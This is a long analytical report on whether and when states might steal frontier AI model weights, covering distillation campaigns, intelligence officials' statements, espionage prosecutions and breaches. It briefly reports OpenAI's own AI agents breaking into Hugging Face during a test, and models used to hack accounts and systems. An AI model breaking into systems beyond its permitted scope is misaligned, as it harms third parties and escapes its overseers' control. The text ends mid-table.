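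People also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress is due to distillation. The same US official said the US government considers it the main reason these models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which is compatible with either view.

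### Does distillation delay a theft or reveal the motive for one?

The companies behind the known campaigns organised tens of thousands of false accounts, so they clearly want what American models can do. But they want it to improve their products, which makes the campaigns much weaker evidence of whether the Chinese government would assign a thousand specialists to stealing the weights. American officials and companies treat the campaigns as evidence of how badly China as a whole wants American AI. The bluntest version of this view is in a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which claims that Beijing "is using stolen intelligence to close the gap".

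On the opposite view, distillation makes theft less worthwhile. As Banerjee notes, closed weights add little when open models are close behind, and distillation helps keep them close at little cost. At an illustrative price of ten dollars per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $100,000, which is 1% of the budget ceiling for an OC4 operation and 0.01% of the ceiling for OC5. Distillation is also fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

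Both views can be right at different times. Distillation gives a state less reason to steal a model that is on sale. It doesn't work on a model that the developer uses only internally, because outsiders can't question it, and Banerjee considers that kind of model most worth stealing. Companies already hold some models back. Anthropic, for example, has offered Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations.

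American companies are also making distillation harder. According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic stopped users in October from altering the record of earlier conversation, a technique used to extract the model's reasoning. A month later, Reuters reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and one person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). That explanation rests on a single anonymous source. In the same week, Z.AI released a much smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it claims matches models three or four times its size, so Chinese companies may be able to make up for some of the lost answers from American models with their own engineering.

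If distillation stops working, Chinese companies could fall further behind. The team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which uses distillation itself, warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. A government that shared this worry might fund original research, or it might decide that stealing the weights was worth the expense. Distillation therefore delays the motive for theft as long as American companies sell their best models and fail to stop others from copying them.

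### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

Stolen weights are worth having only until the thief could download or build a model as good. With a lag of six and a half months after release, that may not be long. Suppose the thief starts copying the weights on release day, takes two months to copy them undetected and needs another month to get the model running. That leaves three and a half months of advantage. If the company had used the model privately for three months before release and the thief had started copying at the beginning of that period, the advantage would last six and a half months.

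The two House committees argue that the lag has already become shorter in places. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, another name for Z.AI, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee notes in its report that Mythos Preview had appeared only five months before, and concludes that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind". Its own example implies a lag of five months, which is close to six. The difference in access is more telling, because anyone could download the Chinese model while the American one was still unavailable to the public. Spies who would have had to steal these hacking skills in April could get something similar for free by September.

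The lag could also grow. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. If the general lag rose to 12 months, the thief who needed three months to copy and install a model would have an advantage of nine months instead of three and a half. Measures that protect the American lead therefore make a stolen model more valuable, although they also leave the thief with fewer chips to run it on.

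### The timing problem

OC5 operations can take years, but a model keeps its lead for only months. If a state started a two-year operation on the day a company released a model, free models would have overtaken that model about a year and a half before the state got the weights. The state therefore has to get into the company first, for example by recruiting staff or breaking into its suppliers, and decide later which model to take.

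Hackers may already be trying to gain such access. Google found in September 2026 that Chinese hackers were targeting proprietary AI research and models at AI companies and other organisations that use AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*. A group linked to China has also been trying since at least April 2025 to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. Neither finding shows how highly the Chinese state ranks these targets.

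The long preparation makes forecasting harder. A state that accepted the company leaders' date of 2028 for automated AI research would already have had to start. Its leaders would have had to approve a top-priority operation based on a forecast, before any model existed to prove the expense was justified.

A state can avoid that gamble by starting small. An OC4 budget could pay for several years of patient recruitment and hacking that the service might have done anyway. When a model appears that the state's leaders badly want, they can raise the priority of an operation that already has people in place. This seems the more likely course, and it is close to what China does in AI 2027. The state could then steal a model within months of making it a top priority, so even though OC5 operations are long, a state aiming for 2028 may not have decided yet.

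### The cost of getting caught

A thief who is caught loses access to the company, and the company tightens its security. The thief's government also faces diplomatic trouble with Washington, which Banerjee thinks is one reason a state would be unlikely to publish stolen weights.

The American response to distillation gives some idea of how large that cost might be. In April a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions on the companies responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. In May, Uren (2026) predicted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the American plan would not frighten China's AI laboratories. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table"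 for distillation that amounted to theft. But by mid-October the government had put none of the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou.

A Chinese official could conclude from this that Washington threatens more than it punishes. But stealing the weights would be much more serious than breaking a company's terms of use, and the November rule shows how the United States could retaliate. Moonshot estimates that losing overseas computing power would delay each generation of its models by six months or more. A theft would gain about that much time for a state six and a half months behind, so losing that computing power in retaliation could cancel the benefit. The threat is weaker now that the rule is in force, because a country that has already lost access to chips has less to fear from being caught.

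### China, Russia and the others

China meets the five conditions better than any other likely thief. It has companies that could build on a stolen model, a very large intelligence service and more AI chips than anyone but the United States. It also has the best alternatives to theft, because its companies can distil American models and do original research. The case for a Chinese theft is stronger if those alternatives stop being enough to keep up than if China's lag behind the United States stays at about six months.

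Russia has fewer alternatives of its own, but like Iran and North Korea, it can download Chinese models. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, named all three countries alongside China as having "significant technical capability" in AI (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*). None of the three has the chips to overtake American companies with a stolen model. They would want it for particular tasks such as hacking, and open models already do some of that work. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, removing the safeguards from an open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. The committee cites public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

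These states may not be able to rely on Chinese models for much longer. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced their models' ability to attack networks. If China goes ahead with its export ban, Russia and North Korea would have more reason to steal a model. They could take it from a Chinese company, which might have what they wanted and weaker defences than an American one.

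The case of a Saudi engineer accused of hiding a recording device at OpenAI suggests that richer states with fewer hackers might rely on employees instead. Such a device records conversations, so it is better suited to learning a company's methods and plans than to taking its weights. The United States has the least reason to steal weights, because the models it could take are behind its own. It would still want to know how good China's best unreleased models are, but its spies could learn that without copying them.

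## What have intelligence officials said?

American intelligence agencies are more likely than outside forecasters to know how highly China or Russia ranks AI models among its targets, because they investigate what foreign services want, but they publish little of what they learn. Since 2024 their officials have said that foreign spies want American technology, including AI. They have rarely mentioned model weights and have not said what year a model might become a priority target.

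### The annual threat assessments

Every year the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, publishes the agencies' joint view of foreign threats. The document mainly covers the year ahead, so it could leave out the theft of an AI model that the agencies expected in 2029.

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) was dated 5 February and released on 11 March. Its technology passage, which the University of South Florida's *US Threat Assessment* (2024) reproduces, listed AI as one of China's five priorities, along with energy, biotechnology, quantum science and semiconductors. It said China was trying to speed up its development through investment, "intellectual property (IP) acquisition and theft", cyber operations and the recruitment of talent. The agencies were describing technology theft in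 general, and did not say in this passage that China steals AI.

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) came closer to that. In its discussion of AI, it said China "has stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property" from companies on three continents to get past technological hurdles. It also said Chinese entities were involved in as much as 80 per cent of US economic espionage cases "as of 2021". That figure predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of spies' interest in today's models.

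The other figure makes a large theft of weights look unlikely, at least among the cases it counts. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so hundreds of gigabytes from all the companies combined would be less than one model's weights. But that much data could include a huge number of design documents, so the figure is compatible with heavy losses of algorithmic secrets. The agencies may also have counted only the thefts they were willing to discuss.

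ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), released on 18 March, has a separate section on AI. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called AI a "major subtheme" in it. US intelligence agencies described China as "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and said China aims to replace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030.

The 2025 and 2026 editions attach only one future date to China's AI ambitions, 2030, which is the target date for a goal rather than a forecast of theft. If China's leaders wanted stolen weights to help meet that goal, a two-year operation would have to start by 2028, but the agencies didn't make that connection.

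The 2026 section attributes China's progress to its talented workforce, large datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. It omits theft, which the agencies listed among China's methods a year earlier. The document's sections on cyber threats and on China do not mention spying on AI companies either.

The change in wording is weak evidence that theft declined. The 2026 edition also says that China is prioritizing a stable economic relationship with the United States, and American diplomacy may have affected how bluntly the agencies wrote. The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment overall but said it "hedges" on specific cyber operations adversaries were carrying out at the time.

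North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false credentials, mainly to raise money and fill gaps in its weapons programmes. In the 2026 edition, the agencies said its growing use of insiders threatens "targets with stronger defensive measures". The passage does not mention AI companies, but a state that already knows how to get its people hired could use the same method at one, where a new employee may have access that a hacker would need months to gain.

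### What serving officials have said about AI companies

In September 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means using the models' answers to train their own. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the agencies urged American companies to detect unusual accounts and patterns of use, subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, and share intelligence with one another. These steps protect a model's answers and would do little against a spy with access to the weights. The agencies said the distillation began by late 2024, but that date does not forecast when spies will target the weights.

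Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was asked specifically about espionage against AI companies in a CNBC interview on 16 October. According to Frudd, he said commercial and state-sponsored espionage were both a reality, and called it "something that our private-sector companies need to be wary of". This is more direct than anything in the annual assessments because it answered a question about AI companies. However, Clayton spoke about espionage in general and in the present tense, and did not say that anyone had tried to take a model's weights or that any state had made doing so a top priority.

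Three days earlier, prosecutors and company officials had announced the arrest of the Saudi engineer accused of hiding a recording device at OpenAI. Clayton said the case "shows the lengths that people will go to" to overtake the United States or stay close to it. Clayton was assuming a motive that prosecutors may not be able to prove. According to the court complaint, staff often used the office for confidential meetings about product plans, strategic decisions, commercial relationships and dealings with the government.

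Clayton leads both the intelligence agencies and the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group that oversees AI policy. The group first met the day before the interview. Its actions included a plan to carry out the voluntary safety accord that technology companies had signed, a study of AI's risks, new committees and regular reports on jobs. Some of the committees may deal with espionage, but the list Frudd reported did not include counterintelligence (detecting and stopping foreign spies).

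Warnings about AI and espionage are often about spies using AI models rather than stealing them. In September, for example, Anthropic reported that Iran's government had used the company's models to track American warships, and that an operation linked to China had used Claude to find and try to recruit Uyghurs in the Syrian army.

### Former officials before Congress

Former government officials can speak more freely, but their information may be out of date and they no longer speak for an agency. Two congressional hearings in the summer of 2026 relied heavily on such witnesses.

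David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified on 25 June at *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026), a hearing of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He said China's intelligence services target companies, universities and researchers in AI, telecommunications, biotechnology, quantum computing and advanced weapons, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*. "Corporate America, professors, academic researchers, are all fair targets," he said.

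Shedd's list describes a service that targets everyone in five fields, which does not necessarily mean that it puts AI models first. Like the threat assessments, the list is better evidence of a broad campaign than of an OC5 operation against one model. His comments on AI itself concerned distillation, which he said lets Chinese companies "leapfrog" years of expensive research.

Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) covers a House Intelligence Committee hearing held on 21 July about threats that had emerged since the attacks of 11 September 2001. It quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush who now runs a security institute at Auburn University. Cilluffo said American intelligence agencies' secrets would always be of "top desire" to foreign services, but that if you were China's Ministry of State Security today, "you're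 looking at frontier model companies".

Cilluffo came closer than any other witness to saying that AI companies are already a priority, putting them alongside the secrets of the intelligence agencies. But he was reasoning about what a sensible Chinese spy would do, and he cited no operation that showed the ministry doing it. He also spoke of companies rather than models, and a service could watch a company closely for its research, staff or government contracts without wanting any particular model.

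H.R. McMaster, a retired general who was national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said American counterintelligence had "lagged way behind". He blamed the focus on terrorism after 2001, which diverted resources from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies in American companies. If he is right, the agencies know less about spying on AI companies than their budgets would suggest. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the range of targets had widened, especially to private companies. He also expected AI to change how agencies detect human spies.

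Defense One noted that the White House had told the national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for it. Recent presidential orders had done more for quantum computing, partly by giving the FBI and the intelligence agencies the job of protecting that research. The gap is better evidence about policy than about the threat, because governments are often slow to act on what their analysts believe. Still, a government convinced that a rival was about to mount its largest operation against AI companies would probably have done at least as much for AI.

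### Feith's counterintelligence threshold

David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, also testified to the House Intelligence Committee. His written testimony, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, called AI companies' capabilities "strategic national assets" and "prime targets for foreign intelligence services". The published text is undated. It refers to a power-grid disturbance on 22 July as recent, so he cannot have submitted it for the hearing on 21 July, and it was online by 3 September 2026.

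Feith named cyber break-ins, disloyal insiders and distillation as the main threats to frontier AI companies. He was one of the few speakers to mention stolen models directly. His testimony opens with an imagined crisis over Taiwan, for which he gave no year, in which China's army uses "a frontier model stolen from a compromised American AI lab" to find weak points in American military networks. He said none of the scenarios in this opening was science fiction and that "pieces of each one" had already happened. For AI companies, he described the theft of documents from Google and the distillation campaigns.

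He also compared AI companies with the Manhattan Project, saying that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only as long as it took Soviet spies to penetrate the project. In fact, Soviet spies were passing on secrets from the project before the first American bomb exploded in 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its own until 1949.

Feith says a startup working on fusion, space or new materials can go from obscurity to strategic importance in a few months, when a prototype works or a military system comes to depend on its product. At that point it has technology that Chinese intelligence "has every reason to acquire", and he says it has crossed a counterintelligence threshold. He compared this to a scene in the film *Oppenheimer* in which a colleague warns the physicist that he is "not just self-important" but "actually important".

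He said the US government has "no systematic mechanism for recognizing when that happens". Officials usually find out because the company wins a defence contract, happens to meet the right person in government, suffers a break-in or discovers a disloyal employee. In the last two cases, spies noticed the company before officials did. China, by contrast, actively looks for such companies through hackers, recruiters, investors, research partners, suppliers and customers.

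The delay adds to the time needed to improve security. Suppose a small company invents a much better way of training AI models in January 2027, and a Chinese service notices in March. American officials find out in January 2028, when the company discovers an intrusion. The company then spends a year on RAND's urgent measures and finishes in January 2029, 22 months after the service took an interest. If American officials had recognised the company's importance in January 2027, it could have finished the same work in January 2028, after ten months of exposure.

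Feith wants the intelligence agencies to identify companies as they cross the threshold and offer them threat intelligence, a named contact, voluntary security assessments and help with vetting investors. Companies that received classified information or sensitive contracts would face stronger obligations. He did not say how officials would measure whether a company had crossed the threshold, which is the difficult part. A rule based on computing power would cover the companies that train the largest models but could miss one whose value lies in an idea.

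Feith's threshold marks when a company becomes worth spying on, which comes before the point at which a model becomes a priority target. A state might assign ten people to a company past the threshold, or a thousand. The threshold depends on how important the technology is, whereas a foreign government decides which targets get priority. Feith treats the frontier AI companies as already past the threshold, so the open question is how much espionage effort they now attract. States also have other targets for that effort. He says chip companies such as TSMC and ASML are counterintelligence targets too, and argues that computing power is China's main constraint.

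### Google's report and Khanna's letters

On the day the distillation advisory came out, Google's Threat Intelligence Group published a report on hackers' growing interest in AI. CNN quoted its conclusion that companies' AI assets, including model weights and cloud computing quotas, have become "high-value targets" for spies, extortionists and people who steal computing resources. Most of the officials did not mention weights.

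The sentence covers thieves with several motives. Some threaten to publish a company's model to extort money, and others steal cloud quotas to get free computing power. Only espionage would lead a state to mount an OC5 operation. The phrase also covers any business with its own AI systems, and many of those businesses have a modest model adapted for one task. Google's analysts see many intrusions, which gives their account of the trend some weight. But Google sells security services and develops frontier models, so it benefits when customers and governments take the threat seriously.

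On 30 September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and asked how the companies protect themselves. Alper's Reuters story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, said few cases of stolen model weights were known. Khanna warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with one click, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

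The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters. Answers to the letters would be valuable because the companies hold records of attempts on weights that outsiders lack. But the answers would be hard to compare, because companies may detect different shares of the attempts against them. If one company faced 40 attempts and detected 30, while another faced 50 and detected five, the first would report six times as many despite being targeted less often. A count would also not show which attempts, if any, were OC5 operations.

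Khanna's warning about one click also overlooks China's shortage of chips, which would limit how much of the American lead a theft could erase.

### What the statements can date

| Speaker | Position | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI | Serving officials | February 2024 | Spying in general; AI is a Chinese priority |
| ODNI | Serving officials | March 2025 | Spying in general; large thefts of intellectual property |
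| ODNI | Serving officials | March 2026 | AI competition; China's goal for 2030 |
| FBI, NSA and CISA | Serving officials | September 2026 | Distillation since late 2024 |
| Clayton | Serving official | October 2026 | Spying on AI companies in general |
| Shedd | Former official | June 2026 | Spying in general; distillation |
| Cilluffo | Former official | July 2026 | Spying on frontier AI companies |
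| Feith | Think-tank fellow | July to early September 2026 | Spying on AI companies; a stolen model in an undated scenario |
| Google | Company | September 2026 | Theft of AI assets, including weights |
| Khanna | Member of Congress | September 2026 | Possible theft of weights |

The statements from 2026 are not all independent evidence, because they draw on the same three cases. Feith discussed the former Google engineer's conviction and the distillation campaigns, Shedd discussed distillation, and Clayton discussed the recording device. None of these cases involved copying a model's weights. Together they support only the conclusion that spying on AI companies was under way by 2026 and that Chinese companies were copying models' abilities by late 2024.

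Nearly everyone involved has a reason to stress the danger. Agencies can use it to ask for money and legal powers, Feith wants a new counterintelligence mission and tighter limits on chip sales, and AI companies want government help and protection from foreign competitors. But a company that admits a break-in may frighten customers and investors, and an agency that describes a foreign operation may reveal how it found out. Public statements could therefore exaggerate the general threat while leaving out the most serious incidents.

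Much of the underlying intelligence is secret. ODNI offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting", and the November 2026 report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee has a classified annex. Members of Congress may know of operations they cannot discuss publicly.

The agencies' silence is therefore only slight evidence that no OC5 operation exists. Suppose that, before the March 2026 assessment, an analyst thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a state was running one against an AI model. Suppose also that the agencies had a 50 per cent chance of knowing about any such operation and, if they knew, a 40 per cent chance of disclosing it. They would then disclose an existing operation 20 per cent of the time, so their silence should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 26 per cent. If McMaster is right that counterintelligence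 has fallen behind, the agencies' chance of knowing might be 25 per cent, and the estimate would fall only to about 28 per cent.

Intelligence agencies do sometimes include dates in their published judgements. The 2026 assessment projects that more than 16,000 missiles will be able to threaten the United States by 2035, up from more than 3,000. It also states that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027". A similar statement about espionage against AI models would answer the timing question more directly than any scenario or poll, but the parts of the 2025 and 2026 assessments on China and technology do not contain one. Either the agencies have reached no such judgement or they have kept it secret.

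## How have the early predictions fared?

By December 2026, few of the dated predictions had reached their deadlines, and there was too little public evidence to settle most of those that had. No government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the closed weights of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no documented case up to December 2025. The incidents that have reached the courts or the press since then concern documents, recordings, login details and customer data. Forecasters also made predictions that are easier to check, about how well companies would protect themselves and how China would organise its research.

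### A conviction, partly overturned

Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, is the only person convicted in these cases. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* announced in January that a jury had found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An economic espionage conviction requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that prosecutors had not proved this and threw out the seven espionage counts but left the trade-secret counts in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

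The ruling concerned what Ding intended between May 2022 and April 2023. He uploaded files to his personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Late in 2023 he applied to a Chinese government programme for attracting technical talent, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, but by then he had finished uploading. While he was copying the files, he dealt with Rongshu, a young Chinese company that offered to make him its chief technology officer. He then founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told its backers that it had experience with Google's computing platform and only needed to "replicate and upgrade it".

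On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Five Chinese entities are on the list (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*). The government can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so they don't fill the gap Chhabria found in the espionage case. The court has established that an insider stole designs for AI supercomputers to advance his own career.

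### A prosecution without a spying charge

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI worked out that it had been there since about 28 September. Security cameras had filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates. Alfozan, a Saudi national who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, had no authority to attend meetings there.

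Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. Prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had been urging him on WhatsApp to come home and join a national AI project, and that he had agreed to go once his OpenAI shares vested (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). They also said he had photographed at least one other hidden recorder. The Indian Express, citing a court filing, reported that he had used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

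Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, although these details suggest it. The indictment of 27 October charges him only with intercepting conversations (Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*), which carries up to five years in prison. In November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

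That month they also argued against bail, citing his frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government and dozens of recorded meetings that touched on "what may be trade secrets" (Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). Judge Alex Tse granted bail on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. The court has set his trial for 20 January, though his lawyers want a delay.

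Trying to hire a well-paid engineer for a national AI project is ordinary recruitment. The case would become state espionage if prosecutors showed that someone in the Saudi government had requested or received the recordings. Even then, it would look nothing like an OC5 operation, since the recorder was built around a hobbyist's circuit board and prosecutors say Alfozan used a chatbot to help design it.

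In the Justice Department's October announcement, FBI director Kash Patel called protecting American AI one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". His remark shows how much effort the defenders are making, which may not match the effort of any foreign intelligence service.

### Break-ins that companies have acknowledged

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to sources in an article carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI says the hacker saw only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed GPT-4 in those channels. After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, sent some board members a memo he had written, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". The public learned of the break-in only in 2024.

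The evidence for unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is second-hand. An automated trader on the forecasting site Manifold, commenting on the market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models…*, wrote that Anthropic had disclosed the access, which came through an outside company, Mercor, and had said explicitly that nobody took the weights. If that is right, the intruders could use the model but not copy it. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking skills, so such access matters more than it would for most models.

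Two security companies broke into AI companies' systems in 2026. Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used one of Anthropic's models to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there into internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI thanked them and said that it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks and that the repository contains no model weights. In late October the startup Cathedral Systems said it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the data as including business contacts and basic account records. Both security companies benefit from publicity about their skills, and the AI companies benefit from making the damage sound small.

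Hacktron's team had three researchers, fewer than the ten people RAND assumes for a cybercrime syndicate. They reached one of the places where algorithmic secrets might be stored, though OpenAI says its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with stricter controls.

The two breaches at Fireworks exposed some weights, but probably not the kind a state would most want. Fireworks serves open models, so the exposed weights were probably customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. Greig reported that Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October and traced it to a well-known criminal group seeking money. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, said those attackers had in some cases reached datasets and partly built models. On 24 October, intruders entered Fireworks' development machines through a cloud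 supplier's systems and gained access to tens of thousands of files. Fireworks called these intruders cybercriminals too, but UNN reported that nobody had identified them.

The consequences spread beyond Fireworks. Uber began notifying almost 150,000 drivers that thieves had taken personal data, and an attacker used a login found in the exposed data to publish a malicious add-on for the coding tool Cursor, according to Inc. Russia. Mercor and Fireworks' cloud host were both suppliers, so in these two incidents the attackers got in through a company other than the one that owned or served the model. A frontier company's own security level may therefore be a poor guide to how secure a copy of its model is when a partner can access it.

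Google's incident responders have also described criminals who hijack other people's paid access to AI models and resell it. Greig reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. These thieves want free use of a model, which they can get far more easily by stealing a password than by stealing the model's weights.

### Complaints from inside OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that staff had warned its leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They said anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. Some staff who raised concerns came away thinking managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Three people also said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools. Will DePue, a researcher who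 resigned in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states, and that it now reviews its tools regularly. In August, according to one of the reporters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. The staff accounts are detailed and consistent, though most are anonymous and some describe practices that OpenAI says it has changed. Staff described how easily a spy could have learned things, but did not claim that one did.

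They also don't independently support Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he worked at the same company, saw the same practices and wrote his memo about them before he published his prediction.

### The scorecard

| Prediction | Due date | What is publicly known in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevo: it is "eminently plausible" that AI models will matter a great deal to national security | Late 2025 | OpenAI put a model at its Critical cyber level in September 2026 | Roughly right, perhaps some months late |
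| Situational Awareness: key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | June 2025 to June 2026 | Chinese companies distilled American models; no confirmed leak of methods | Unproven |
| Dean: leading American companies stay at SL2 for weights | Through 2025 | Thiergart put most of them between SL2 and SL3 in May 2025; no public audit | Probably right |
| Dean: those companies reach SL3 for weights | During 2026 | OpenAI moved engineers to security; outsiders still got into internal systems | Undecided |
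| Dean: offices and staff stay easy to spy on | Through 2026 | Hidden recorder and Hacktron break-in at OpenAI | Right so far |
| AI 2027: China begins merging its AI companies' work | Mid-2026 | Chinese companies still release rival models | Apparently missed |
| Dean: China's companies stay open and keep few secrets | Until early 2027 | Alibaba withheld its latest flagship's weights; China proposed an export ban | Partly wrong |
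| Dean: China stays about six months behind | Until early 2027 | One estimate puts the gap at six and a half months | Right so far |
| AI 2027: China steals the leading American model | February 2027 | No confirmed theft | Not yet due |

The period in which Aschenbrenner predicted secrets would leak ended in June 2026 without a confirmed case. Distillation comes closest, but it reveals little about how a developer trained its model. Ding's documents do not count either, because he copied them before the period began and they described hardware and the software that runs it. The forecast could still be correct, but if Harris and Harris were right that China already had the companies' algorithmic secrets by April 2025, Aschenbrenner's date was too late.

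Dean's most accurate prediction was about offices. He wrote that, through 2026, a fairly amateur attempt could probably steal important insights, for example by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000 or sending one employee a deceptive email. Prosecutors say they found recordings of OpenAI meetings from throughout September on Alfozan's computer, but staff discovered the conference-room device only at the end of the month. If the recordings are genuine, someone recorded confidential meetings for weeks without being noticed, which is the kind of cheap, successful spying Dean had in mind.

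His estimate of how many employees are leaking is harder to check. At his peak rate, about 20 people with access to the leading American company's secrets would have been passing them to China in 2026. The public record for OpenAI contains one engineer, whom prosecutors have not accused of giving anything to China or anyone else. Either Dean's rate is too high or nearly all the leakers remain unknown.

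Dean's prediction about SL3 can't be judged yet because none of the year's break-ins tested that level of security. SL3, as Dean uses the term, covers only the weights, so a company could reach it and still lose its code, Slack messages and meeting notes. OpenAI reassigned engineers in August, which fits his expectation that companies would take security more seriously in 2026. But the timing may owe more to an embarrassing incident in July, when OpenAI's own AI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

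By August the AI Futures Project had seen no sign of the merger of Chinese developers that AI 2027 places in mid-2026. In September American agencies still named six separate Chinese developers, and in November Moonshot and Z.AI each had their own release schedules. A government could begin such a merger quietly, so the lack of signs is weaker evidence that none has begun than that none is complete. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the merger would happen in December 2026, so the coming months are a better test than the past ones.

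Chinese companies have also become more guarded sooner than Dean expected. He reasoned that they would share their work freely while they were behind, because they would gain more from one another than they would lose to the Americans. He missed two other motives for secrecy. Officials worried that foreigners would use Chinese models for cyberattacks, and Alibaba may have wanted customers to pay.

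### How much silence proves

The lack of a confirmed theft is evidence against theft only to the extent that a theft would have become public by now. For that to happen, someone has to notice the copying and realise that it included the weights, and then the company or a government has to announce it or a journalist has to find out. Fireworks told its customers about the October breaches because it had lost their data. A company whose own weights were copied would still have the original file and might have no customers to warn. OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning very large share offerings, which gives them a reason to avoid bad news.

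The delays in the known cases vary a great deal.

| Case | Began | Became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
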